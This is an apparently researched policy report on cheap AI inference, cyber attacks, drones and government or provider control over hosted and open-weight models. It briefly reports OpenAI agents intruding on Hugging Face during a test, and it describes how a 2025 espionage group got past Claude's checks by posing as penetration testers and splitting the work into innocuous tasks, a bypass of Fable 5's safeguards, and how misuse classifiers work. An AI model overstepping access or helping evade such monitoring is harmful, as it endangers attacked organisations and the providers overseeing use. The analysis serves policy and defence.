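| **The Last Ones**, reported July 2026 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 of 32 steps on average; 1 full run in 10 | 100 million tokens |
| **The Last Ones**, reported July 2026 | Leading closed American models | 28.5 of 32 steps on average; 6 or 7 full runs in 10 for the best two | 100 million tokens |
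| **Zero Energy**, reported December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 11 full runs in 11 completed attempts | $429 (median) |
| **Zero Energy**, reported December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | 12 full runs in 12 | $168 (median) |

Woodward and Rogoyski relay the March figures from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier, but it did badly at analysing unfamiliar software and managing several processes at once. The NCSC added that the models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

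AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July. CAISI (2026) concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. In a separate test of 41 recent flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 cases on average. The closed models ran without their usual safeguards, so customers would not get those results from the public versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

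At Moonshot's list price, 100 million input tokens for K3 would cost $300, or $30 if the company billed them all at the lower rate for repeated text, plus the cost of output. At one success in ten attempts, each success would cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. That is more than GPT-6.2 Astra needed for a harder network, but an armed group could easily afford it.

The December test was harder because its designers had not planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the test with the security firm SpecterOps and expected it to remain difficult for much longer. GPT-5.6 Sol, released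 in July, failed every time, while the median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI switched off their safeguards against hacking. The network had automatic defences but no security team watching it, so the test did not measure whether the models could escape detection. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, similar to that of an attacker who already had a foothold. However, the models had no passwords or internet access. The network was smaller than most real ones, so there was less to search but there were also fewer ways in. AISI regards the results as a minimum because it believes the models can do more than the test required.

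The prices in the table don't form a trend, because the networks differ. The £65 bought a partial attack, and the $168 bought the complete takeover of a much better-protected network. The figures cover only the use of the model. A real operation also needs people to choose the target, hide where the attack came from and use what it yields.

An armed group can't simply buy the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI tested. OpenAI released the model with its safeguards on and limits the more permissive version to approved security specialists. Open-weight models can be used without such approval. If they stay six or seven months behind closed models in hacking, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027.

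Attackers are already using the weaker models. In November 2026, the NCSC reported that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. It attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude also relied mostly on common tools, and had to check by hand for results the model had made up. So far, AI mainly lets attackers try familiar methods against many more targets.

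### What inference doesn't buy

A force needs sensors to find a convoy before it can attack with a $450 drone, and good sensors are expensive. The American V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that can search for targets well beyond the range of an FPV pilot, costs about a million dollars. In one trial that the Kyiv Independent describes, a V-BAT photographed a parked car and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the car on its own. Light rain blurred the cheap drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered.

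Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukraine got its results by retraining public models on its own footage from the front. The defence ministry also selects useful footage and lets companies train models on it in a protected setting. An army at peace has no such footage, and Ukraine's may be little help in spotting a pickup truck under trees in the Sahel. The models need continual retraining because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys. Most of Ukraine's footage comes from cheap analogue cameras, which limits its usefulness.

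**Communications.** A guided drone can fly the last few hundred metres without a link to its pilot, but it needs one until then. The crew also needs to know where friendly soldiers are. Ukraine increasingly requires its drones to feed a shared digital map of the battlefield, which depends on secure connections between hundreds of units. A force without such a network can buy the same drones but may hit its own soldiers with them.

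**Training** is the one item on the list that AI clearly makes cheaper. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate a drone's autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, while flying one by hand takes far more practice. A small army still needs technicians who can repair the drones, update their software and work out why a batch has started missing targets.

Drones that cost $450 each are useful only if a force can keep buying them by the thousand. China has banned the sale of key drone parts and electronics to Ukraine, which has enough industry and allies to get them elsewhere. A smaller force under a similar ban might have to stop using drones.

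An army needs doctrine that sets out who may order a strike, how drones and artillery will work together, and what a unit does when its drones stop working. Ukraine learned through years of fighting to use small drones to wear down the defences around important targets before artillery fired on them. Another army can't gain that experience by downloading software.

In cyber operations, small militaries and armed groups mostly lack skilled people. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that national cyber defence still needs a well-educated workforce and institutions that build security into everyday work, and that defenders must now also learn to use AI tools.

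### Horowitz on adoption, Gilli and Gilli on drones

The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) why some military innovations spread faster than others. His adoption-capacity theory has two main variables. Financial intensity is an innovation's cost per unit, allowing for whether civilian industry already makes much of what the innovation requires. Organisational capital is an organisation's ability to change how it works, which Horowitz judges by how much it experiments, how broadly it defines its purpose and how old it is.

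A costly innovation that fits existing routines tends to favour rich states, because they can buy it, while a cheap one that requires a new way of working favours young or flexible organisations, even poor ones. Aircraft carriers required both money and major reorganisation, so very few navies adopted them fully. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, and many younger groups adopted it, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not. Horowitz attributes this partly to the older groups' established ways of fighting.

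On this theory, cheap inference lowers the financial barrier but not the organisational one. Forces that are poor but quick to change should gain the most, and rich armies that merely add AI to old routines should gain the least. Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI with commercial uses would spread faster than AI with only military uses, and the vision software in Ukraine's drones fits that prediction well.

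In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea and Mauro Gilli concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were greatly exaggerated. Many analysts at the time expected armed drones to spread everywhere because the technology was cheap and used commercial parts. Gilli and Gilli argued that advanced drones are hard to design and build, and that using them takes trained crews, airfields, satellite links, intelligence analysts and considerable organisation. Even Britain, France and Germany had struggled to produce or adopt them.

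Under both theories, hardware alone is not enough. They differ on how far a poor force can get with simple equipment and some outside help, and a fair amount of evidence on that has emerged since 2016.

### Turkish drones and armed groups' bombers

Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, an armed drone about the size of a light aircraft, costs around $5 million, much less than the larger American Reaper. By 2025 its manufacturer, Baykar, had signed export contracts for it with more than 30 countries, including Ethiopia, Mali, Burkina Faso and Togo, a far wider spread than Gilli and Gilli had expected.

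Their argument about support costs has held up better. In 2021, Poland agreed to pay $270 million for 24 TB2s. That was more than $11 million each, about twice the price of the aircraft alone, because the contract also covered control stations, weapons, training and spare parts. Poor states could adopt the TB2 because Turkey sold most of the support organisation they lacked along with the aircraft.

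Results depended heavily on the opponent. In 2020, Azerbaijan used TB2s and Israeli attack drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour and air defence in a 44-day war. In late 2021, drones from several countries, including Turkey, helped Ethiopia's government stop a Tigrayan advance towards the capital. One strike in January 2022 killed more than 50 displaced people in a camp at Dedebit. Ukraine's TB2s did well against Russia for a few weeks in 2022, then largely disappeared from the front as Russian air defences improved.

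Mali's experience with drones is discouraging for other low-resource states. It received its first Bayraktar TB2 drones in late 2022, and a year later they helped the army retake the northern town of Kidal. Yet by the autumn of 2025, jihadist fighters were blocking fuel deliveries to the capital, Bamako. The drones could find and hit a column of trucks, but they could not hold roads or win villagers' support.

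Armed groups acquired a much cheaper kind of air power. The Islamic State fitted small commercial drones with grenades and bombs, and in October 2016 one of its drones killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said the group once flew about 70 drones within 24 hours during the battle for Mosul, and that they nearly halted the Iraqi advance. The attacks declined later in 2017 as the Iraqi side brought in jammers and the group lost its workshops.

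The practice has since spread to groups with no connection to the Islamic State. Colombia's defence ministry counted 115 drone attacks in 2024. In Myanmar, resistance groups used cheap drones to help capture dozens of army bases in late 2023. The army then bought large numbers of drones and jammers, many from China, and retook several towns in 2025. Chinese pressure on the groups and their supplies also helped the army.

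Horowitz's theory fits this record better. Young organisations with little money adopted cheap drones quickly and used them inventively, as they had done with suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli were largely right about advanced drones facing a capable enemy, but they underestimated how useful a mediocre drone would be against an enemy without air defences, and how willing suppliers would be to sell training and support. Both points apply to AI. A provider that sells a finished system with staff to run it can quickly raise a weak army's capability, and can also withdraw it.

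In Myanmar and Mosul, the armed groups' advantage lasted from several months to about two years. It ended when the state bought the same kind of equipment in greater numbers or found a cheap countermeasure. Vision guidance may make the next advantage last longer, because jammers, which have been the cheapest defence available to poor states, are much less effective against a drone that no longer needs its radio link near the target.

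### Weak forces, strong forces and defenders

When both sides get the same technology, the larger force usually keeps its lead. Suppose one army launches 1,000 drones a day and its smaller neighbour launches 100. If 15% hit their targets, the larger army gets 150 hits and the smaller one gets 15. If better guidance raises the rate to 75% for both, they get 750 and 75. The ratio is still ten to one, but the larger army's lead has grown from 135 hits to 675.

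But the smaller army may not need to win the exchange. If 75 hits a day are enough to stop an armoured advance, the guidance has saved the smaller army. Cheap guided weapons therefore help a weak force most when it only has to deny the enemy something, such as a road or a town, and much less when it has to take ground and govern it. This probably favours a small state facing invasion by a larger one. It also favours insurgents who only have to make the government's roads unusable.

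Drones can also protect a defender's cities. The Fourth Law makes a module that picks out Russia's long-range Shahed-type attack drones in a thermal image so that an interceptor's pilot can chase them, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Receive Modules That Automatically Target Shahed Drones*. An interceptor costing a few thousand dollars is far better suited to stopping a cheap attack drone than a million-dollar air-defence missile. But interceptors need radar or other sensors to warn of the attack in time, and many low-resource states have little radar coverage outside their main airports.

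In cyberspace, an under-resourced defender is in a worse position. Imagine a government with 20 ministries, each with a weakly protected network like The Last Ones, and an attacker who already has initial access to all of them. If Kimi K3 succeeds in one attempt out of ten, the chance that it takes over at least one ministry is

1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

The 20 attempts would cost at most $6,000 in input tokens at the list price. Active defenders would lower the odds of success, though many poor governments have none. If basic precautions, such as installing updates and removing default passwords, cut the chance of success at each ministry to 1%, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once falls to 18%. These precautions don't require AI, but each ministry needs someone to carry them out, and such governments tend to lack those staff.

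The same models can help defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used open-weight models to fend off an intrusion by OpenAI's agents during a test that had gone wrong, according to The Decoder. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes a British official as saying that the government now finds weaknesses that would previously have taken weeks or months to discover. Software companies are also fixing flaws much faster. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

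A low-resource state benefits from getting these fixes free. But attackers can use AI to turn published fixes into attacks, as GLM-5.3 did in the Firefox experiment, so an understaffed ministry falls further behind as more fixes appear.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. One likely reason is that mistakes are more serious for defenders. An attacker whose agent fails at one network can try the next, while a defender whose agent wrongly shuts down a hospital's records has caused the harm it was meant to prevent. A rich organisation can pay staff to supervise its defensive agents around the clock, but a poor one must either let them act unsupervised or not use them.

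Cheap inference seems to help attackers against weak defenders more clearly than it helps weak forces against strong ones. Strong states keep most of their advantage over weak ones because they can buy more of everything and already have the sensors, networks and trained people that make AI useful. The balance of power may shift most between low-resource states and the criminals, rebels and hostile neighbours who attack them. These states can't stop attackers from downloading a model. But software updates, backups and a few competent administrators cost much less than an army, and they would blunt most of the attacks the NCSC has seen so far.

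## Control over models reached through a provider

An attacker who uses a hosted model is working on someone else's computers. The owner can watch the work and stop it, and the owner's government can order it stopped. In September 2025, Anthropic used its control over its hosted models to break up a spying operation against about 30 organisations. In June 2026, the US government's control over Anthropic led to everyone losing access to the company's two newest models, one of them for nearly three weeks.

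### What a provider can see and do

A provider has each customer's email address, usually a payment card, and an internet address that shows roughly where the customer is. This is enough to refuse service to whole countries, as the main American chatbot companies do with Russia and Cuba. But determined users can borrow a card, disguise their location or buy access from an illegal reseller.

A provider that deletes customers' requests immediately can't investigate misuse discovered later. Anthropic therefore required customers of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, a policy that Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) admits hurt its standing with customers. Under that policy, a provider serving the health ministry's thousand clinics would hold about 1.2 million nurses' questions at any time. Even if the questions didn't include patients'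 names, anyone reading them could spot a cholera outbreak before the minister announced it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several ways of stopping misuse. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests and searches past use for suspicious patterns. Smaller AI systems called classifiers also check each conversation as it happens and block anything that looks harmful. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that a trick that gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous. This safety margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, the classifiers may block an administrator's request to look for security holes in her own ministry's software.

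Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms, because misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag about 101,000 requests, and only 990 of them will be malicious. The provider can block all the flagged requests automatically, but it can't reasonably close an account over one flag, so it has to look at what the account does over time.

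### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into computer networks. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group broke into a handful of its targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

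The operators pretended to be security professionals testing their clients' defences and divided the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate, so checks on individual requests had little to detect. The sustained activity eventually exposed them. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests at several per second, faster than any human operator could have managed.

Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Anthropic did not say when the operation began, so the ten days are not a measure of how long the spies had gone unnoticed.

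In this case Anthropic, as the provider, could see one group attacking about 30 organisations, whereas each target could see at most the intrusion into its own network. A government with no security team of its own may first learn of an intrusion from a foreign AI company's warning.

But the warning came after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic found signs that the operators had passed their network access to other teams, and closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a network. Anthropic can also monitor only its own models. A banned group can open new accounts, go to another company or download an open-weight model. A group that worked at a human pace would also have been harder to notice.

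Nearly everything known about the case comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. Woodward and Rogoyski note that nobody has independently verified how successful the campaign was. Similar campaigns followed. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 separate groups under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. These are the groups Anthropic caught, and it is unknown how many it missed.

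### The withdrawal of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one.

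On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models would reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

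The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws the model identified were minor. It later found in tests that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify them too. If so, this bypass gave a foreign spy nothing new. The government could still reasonably worry that someone would find a broader bypass, since the model behind Fable 5 was far better at hacking than K2.7.

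On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted routine programming work more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30.

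| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **June 9** | On general sale | Selected security partners |
| **June 12** | Nobody | Nobody |
| **June 26** | Nobody | Approved American organisations, with their foreign employees |
| **July 1** | On general sale worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks continuing about others |

The order did less damage than it could have because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, though some businesses had already built it into their work and had to stop in the middle of tasks. The health ministry's clinics would probably have been using an older, cheaper model and might not have noticed. A similar order against a model the clinics had used for two years would do much more damage.

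### Access to a running service as an export

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that an export control on AI might cover. The clearest is the model's weights, but the provider keeps the weights of a hosted model, so controlling them would affect its foreign employees and hardly any customers. The second is particular outputs, such as code for attacking a network. The broadest is all use of the running model by foreigners, which the June order covered, so the order would apply even to a foreign nurse asking about a fever.

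The United States had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May. The Commerce Department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

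Commerce based its order partly on rules about military intelligence users in named countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for using those rules to restrict all foreigners. An American customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government soon withdrew it, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

The procedure also offered little protection. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A foreign government that wanted to object would have had no draft to comment on or published standard to cite.

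### Government access before release

The US government has also sought access to models before they go on sale. On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government up to 30 days' early access to their strongest models. Just Security points out that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, and that Trump could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

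In practice, developers have found it hard to refuse government requests to limit access to their models. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun deciding which companies and other bodies could use new frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

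The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two months later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

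A 30-day delay matters most to a ministry defending a network, because attackers may already be using a similar model. If developers postpone public release for the review, the measured lag of open-weight models will also shrink, even though those models will be no closer to the frontier.

### Watching traffic and cutting it off

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described two powers of this kind in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). When most of a network's traffic passes through a few hubs, a state with authority over a hub can monitor the traffic (the panopticon effect) and cut others off from the network (the chokepoint effect). SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, has given the United States both powers. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American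 and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hubs are a few companies and their clouds. The espionage case shows the panopticon effect at its most useful, and the June order shows the chokepoint effect. The US government may also be gaining a clearer view of how these models are used. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to tell the government promptly about significant misuse patterns and to share its threat reports before publishing them. This could help catch more spies, but it also gives foreign ministries that use Claude for confidential work reason for concern.

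A provider's power to cut off customers makes a hosted model governable, but also unreliable for everyone who depends on it. Without this power, the provider would have had to let the espionage continue. But honest customers have to trust both the provider and its government to use it well.

Finer control would help only some customers. Anthropic could close particular accounts in 2025, but in June 2026 it had to shut out everybody because it couldn't tell who was foreign. Better identity checks would have spared Americans, but foreigners might then have waited longer, because American customers' financial losses gave the government a strong reason to settle quickly. The return of Mythos 5 supports this suspicion. Once Commerce could exempt organisations by name, the approved American ones got the model back first, while Anthropic was still negotiating over its international partners.

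The June order may have been less hostile than it seems. An analysis published by the privacy association IAPP argues that officials were trying to deal with a safety problem and used export law because it was the only tool immediately available. Foreigners were affected because of how that law works. This may well be right, but a hospital in a dependent state can lose its AI service entirely even if the order was not meant to harm its country.

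### Whether a cut-off drives states away

Politicians in several countries concluded that depending on foreign AI is risky. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warning that a nation dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". In India, Kohli (2026) argued for domestic AI within two days of the order, in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says countries may turn to Chinese AI, and CEPA, another American think tank, writes that European and Asian customers are already looking for alternatives.

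Looking for another provider is much easier than switching to one. The European Commission proposed its technological sovereignty package earlier in June, before the order, so the package can't be a response to it. The share of national AI projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose between April and August, but that period began two months before the order. A good test would compare foreign and American customers' spending on American models before and after June 12. If the order frightened foreign customers away, their share of spending should have fallen and stayed down after July 1.

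Satellite navigation has a longer record. The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces and let civilians use a deliberately degraded signal, accurate to about 100 metres. It stopped degrading the signal in May 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to lead even allies to build their own systems. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its Soviet-era GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

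The precedent supports the claim only in part. China and Russia wanted satellite navigation for their own armed forces and would probably have built it whatever the United States promised. Europe also wanted the industrial business, and it continued with Galileo after the United States announced in 2007 that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. Galileo began offering services in 2016, and BeiDou completed its global network in 2020.

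No low-resource state built a satellite navigation system, but these states still gained from the rivalry between such systems. An ordinary phone can now use several at once, and the phone's owner may not notice if one fails. Hardly anyone stopped using GPS. If AI follows this pattern, a few large powers will build alternatives, and small states will keep using American models while adding others.

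AI differs from GPS in ways that should make this happen faster. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone and collect no information about who receives the signal, so countries that depended on GPS risked being cut off but not being watched. A state that uses hosted AI faces both risks. Alternatives also already exist. Europe waited about 16 years after 2000 for Galileo, whereas a ministry can open an account with a Chinese or French AI company today. It would then depend on Beijing or Paris, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict its companies' future models too.

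### Promises of access

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees like those for energy and weapons supplies. Under these guarantees, the United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its partners first and exempt their essential services. If the exemptions named hospitals and national security teams in advance, an order like the one in June would do much less harm.

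Such a guarantee would probably fail when it was most needed. Any American government would insist on an exception for national security, and national security was the reason for the June order. A contract with the provider is even weaker, since Anthropic wanted to keep selling Fable 5 and could not. Foreign revenue gives developers a reason to lobby for their customers, but it didn't prevent the order.

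A law would be more credible than a minister's assurance. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set standards and a defined process for doing so. Courts could then enforce them, and changing them would take a vote in Congress instead of a letter. The law would still protect foreigners only if Congress chose to, and Congress has less reason to because they don't vote in American elections.

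**Notice periods.** How much a warning helps depends on how fast the customer can switch. Suppose the withdrawal lasts D days, the ministry needs s days to move to another model, and it gets n days' notice. It then goes without a model for

days lost = the smaller of D and s − n

or for no days at all if n is at least as large as s. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. A ministry that needed 30 days to switch would have lost all 19. Two weeks' notice would have cut the loss only to 16 days, and a month's notice would have removed it.

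A government is least likely to allow notice when it thinks a model is dangerous, since a warning would give spies a month to exploit it. The ministry can more realistically ask for notice when a provider retires an old model for commercial reasons, which happens more often. For sudden orders, it can instead reduce its switching time, s. If it has rehearsed the move and can switch in two days, it loses two days even without notice, and it doesn't have to rely on anyone's promise.

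A provider could more credibly promise to keep an older model running than to guarantee access to its newest one. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout June, and when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic sends it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A government worried about the newest model's hacking skills has little reason to object to last year's model. For the clinics, guaranteed access to an older model would be nearly as good as guaranteed access to the newest, and a small state has a much better chance of getting it.

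**The American AI export programme.** The US government also promotes AI sales abroad through packages of products from several companies. In November 2026, the Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages, and it was due to open applications for specific foreign deals on November 30, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). Federal help is conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026). In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the programme might merely approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If it does, it will do little for countries that companies consider too poor to be worth selling to.

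Buying the chips, the cloud and the model as a package could lower the price or bring in finance, but it also puts all three under one government's control. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise buyers to demand enforceable guarantees of continued service. Getting them takes bargaining power, and rich states have more of it. In November, Qatar made a deal for tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The U.S. government might listen to the Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, but it probably wouldn't listen to Malawi unless Malawi were part of a larger group.

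Countries can fall back on model weights stored domestically if providers close all their accounts, but regulation of renting chips abroad to run those weights is tightening. On November 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around American chip restrictions. Cloud companies may respond by asking all foreign customers more questions, including clinics, which the rule does not target.

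A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs American national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and to keep control of their own systems, so the United States doesn't rely on promises for its own security. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that Washington then forced Anthropic to treat allies in the way the memorandum says no supplier should be able to treat the United States.

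A small state can copy this policy cheaply, because a second account costs almost nothing until someone uses it. If each of two providers is unavailable for 19 days a year at random times, both will be unavailable at once for only about one day a year. This holds only if the interruptions are independent, which is unlikely if both providers are American. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

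A Chinese provider would be a better second supplier for that reason, though the ministry would have to accept Chinese access to whatever it sent. The ministry should also read the conditions of any American package before signing. The United Arab Emirates had to accept limits on its cooperation with China to get American technology, and a poorer state that agreed to similar terms could lose its Chinese supplier, which is its best protection against being cut off.

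## Control over models run from downloaded weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, see what users ask or close anyone's account. Governments can still influence which models developers release, who gets the chips and what public bodies may buy, and possible victims can protect themselves. These measures slow many users down, but none of them reliably stops a determined group that already has the files and a server.

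### What a developer gives up

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026. The files total 1,561 gigabytes, which take about 35 hours to download over a 100-megabit connection, and anyone who has them can pass them on by hard drive. Notebookcheck notes that even an American ban on the model would not remove the copies already in circulation.

Moonshot also can't see what people do with those copies. Anthropic caught the spies of 2025 because they sent thousands of requests to its servers. If they had run K3 on their own machine, only their targets could have noticed them. Users can also remove an open-weight model's built-in safeguards at little cost.

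Copies are also hard to trace. In a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose its origin. A health ministry that buys record-keeping software from a local firm may not know which model the software uses, or that the model's developer has since published a correction.

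Supporters of open weights accept much of this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter with more than 200 signatories, concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace.

### Where control is still possible

The table compares the remaining control points across the three ways a state can obtain inference. The first column lists each control point and who holds it.

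| Control point and its holder | Hosted access to a closed model | Open-weight model on rented foreign servers | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision to release** (the developer or its government) | The developer can withdraw the model later | Nobody can reverse it | Nobody can reverse it |
| **Testing before release** (developers and government institutes) | The developer can fix what the tests missed | Fixes reach only users who install them | Fixes reach only users who install them |
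| **Download sites** (companies such as Hugging Face) | Not involved | Can slow access until other copies appear | Can slow access until other copies appear |
| **Customer checks** (providers and cloud companies) | The provider can refuse or cut off a customer | The cloud company can refuse or cut off a customer | No company to make them |
| **Chip exports and location checks** (mainly the US government) | Affect the provider | Affect where cloud companies can build | Can delay or block a purchase, but do little afterwards |
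| **Procurement rules** (governments and large buyers) | Bind public bodies and their suppliers | Bind them if they know which model they use | Bind them if they know which model they use |
| **Defences in society** (anyone with something to protect) | Work | Work | Work |

A state that moves from hosted access to self-hosting escapes most of these controls, as does an armed group that can get the necessary hardware.

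### Release and testing

If a developer keeps a model's weights private, nobody can download them unless someone steals them. But this protects the public only if every other developer with an equally dangerous model does the same. If ten companies can build such a model and each has an independent 10% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 65%.

Chinese developers have had good commercial reasons to publish weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a product director at Z.ai who said that companies do so partly to win acceptance abroad. A licence lets the developer keep some legal control. K3's licence requires a separate agreement from anyone who sells access to the model and has annual revenue above $20 million, and products with more than 100 million monthly users must display the model's name. Neither condition affects the health ministry,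 and an armed group would ignore the licence anyway.

Developers can also release a model in stages. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service for 11 days before it published the weights. A longer gap would give outside testers time to examine a model while the developer could still withhold the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying each degree of openness to safety test results. It found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

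People who disagree about much else support testing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers, according to an article in Just Security. Another Just Security article suggests starting with voluntary standards from the US standards agency, NIST. Cloud companies would adopt them to satisfy large customers, and government contracts would later make them compulsory. NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information followed this path.

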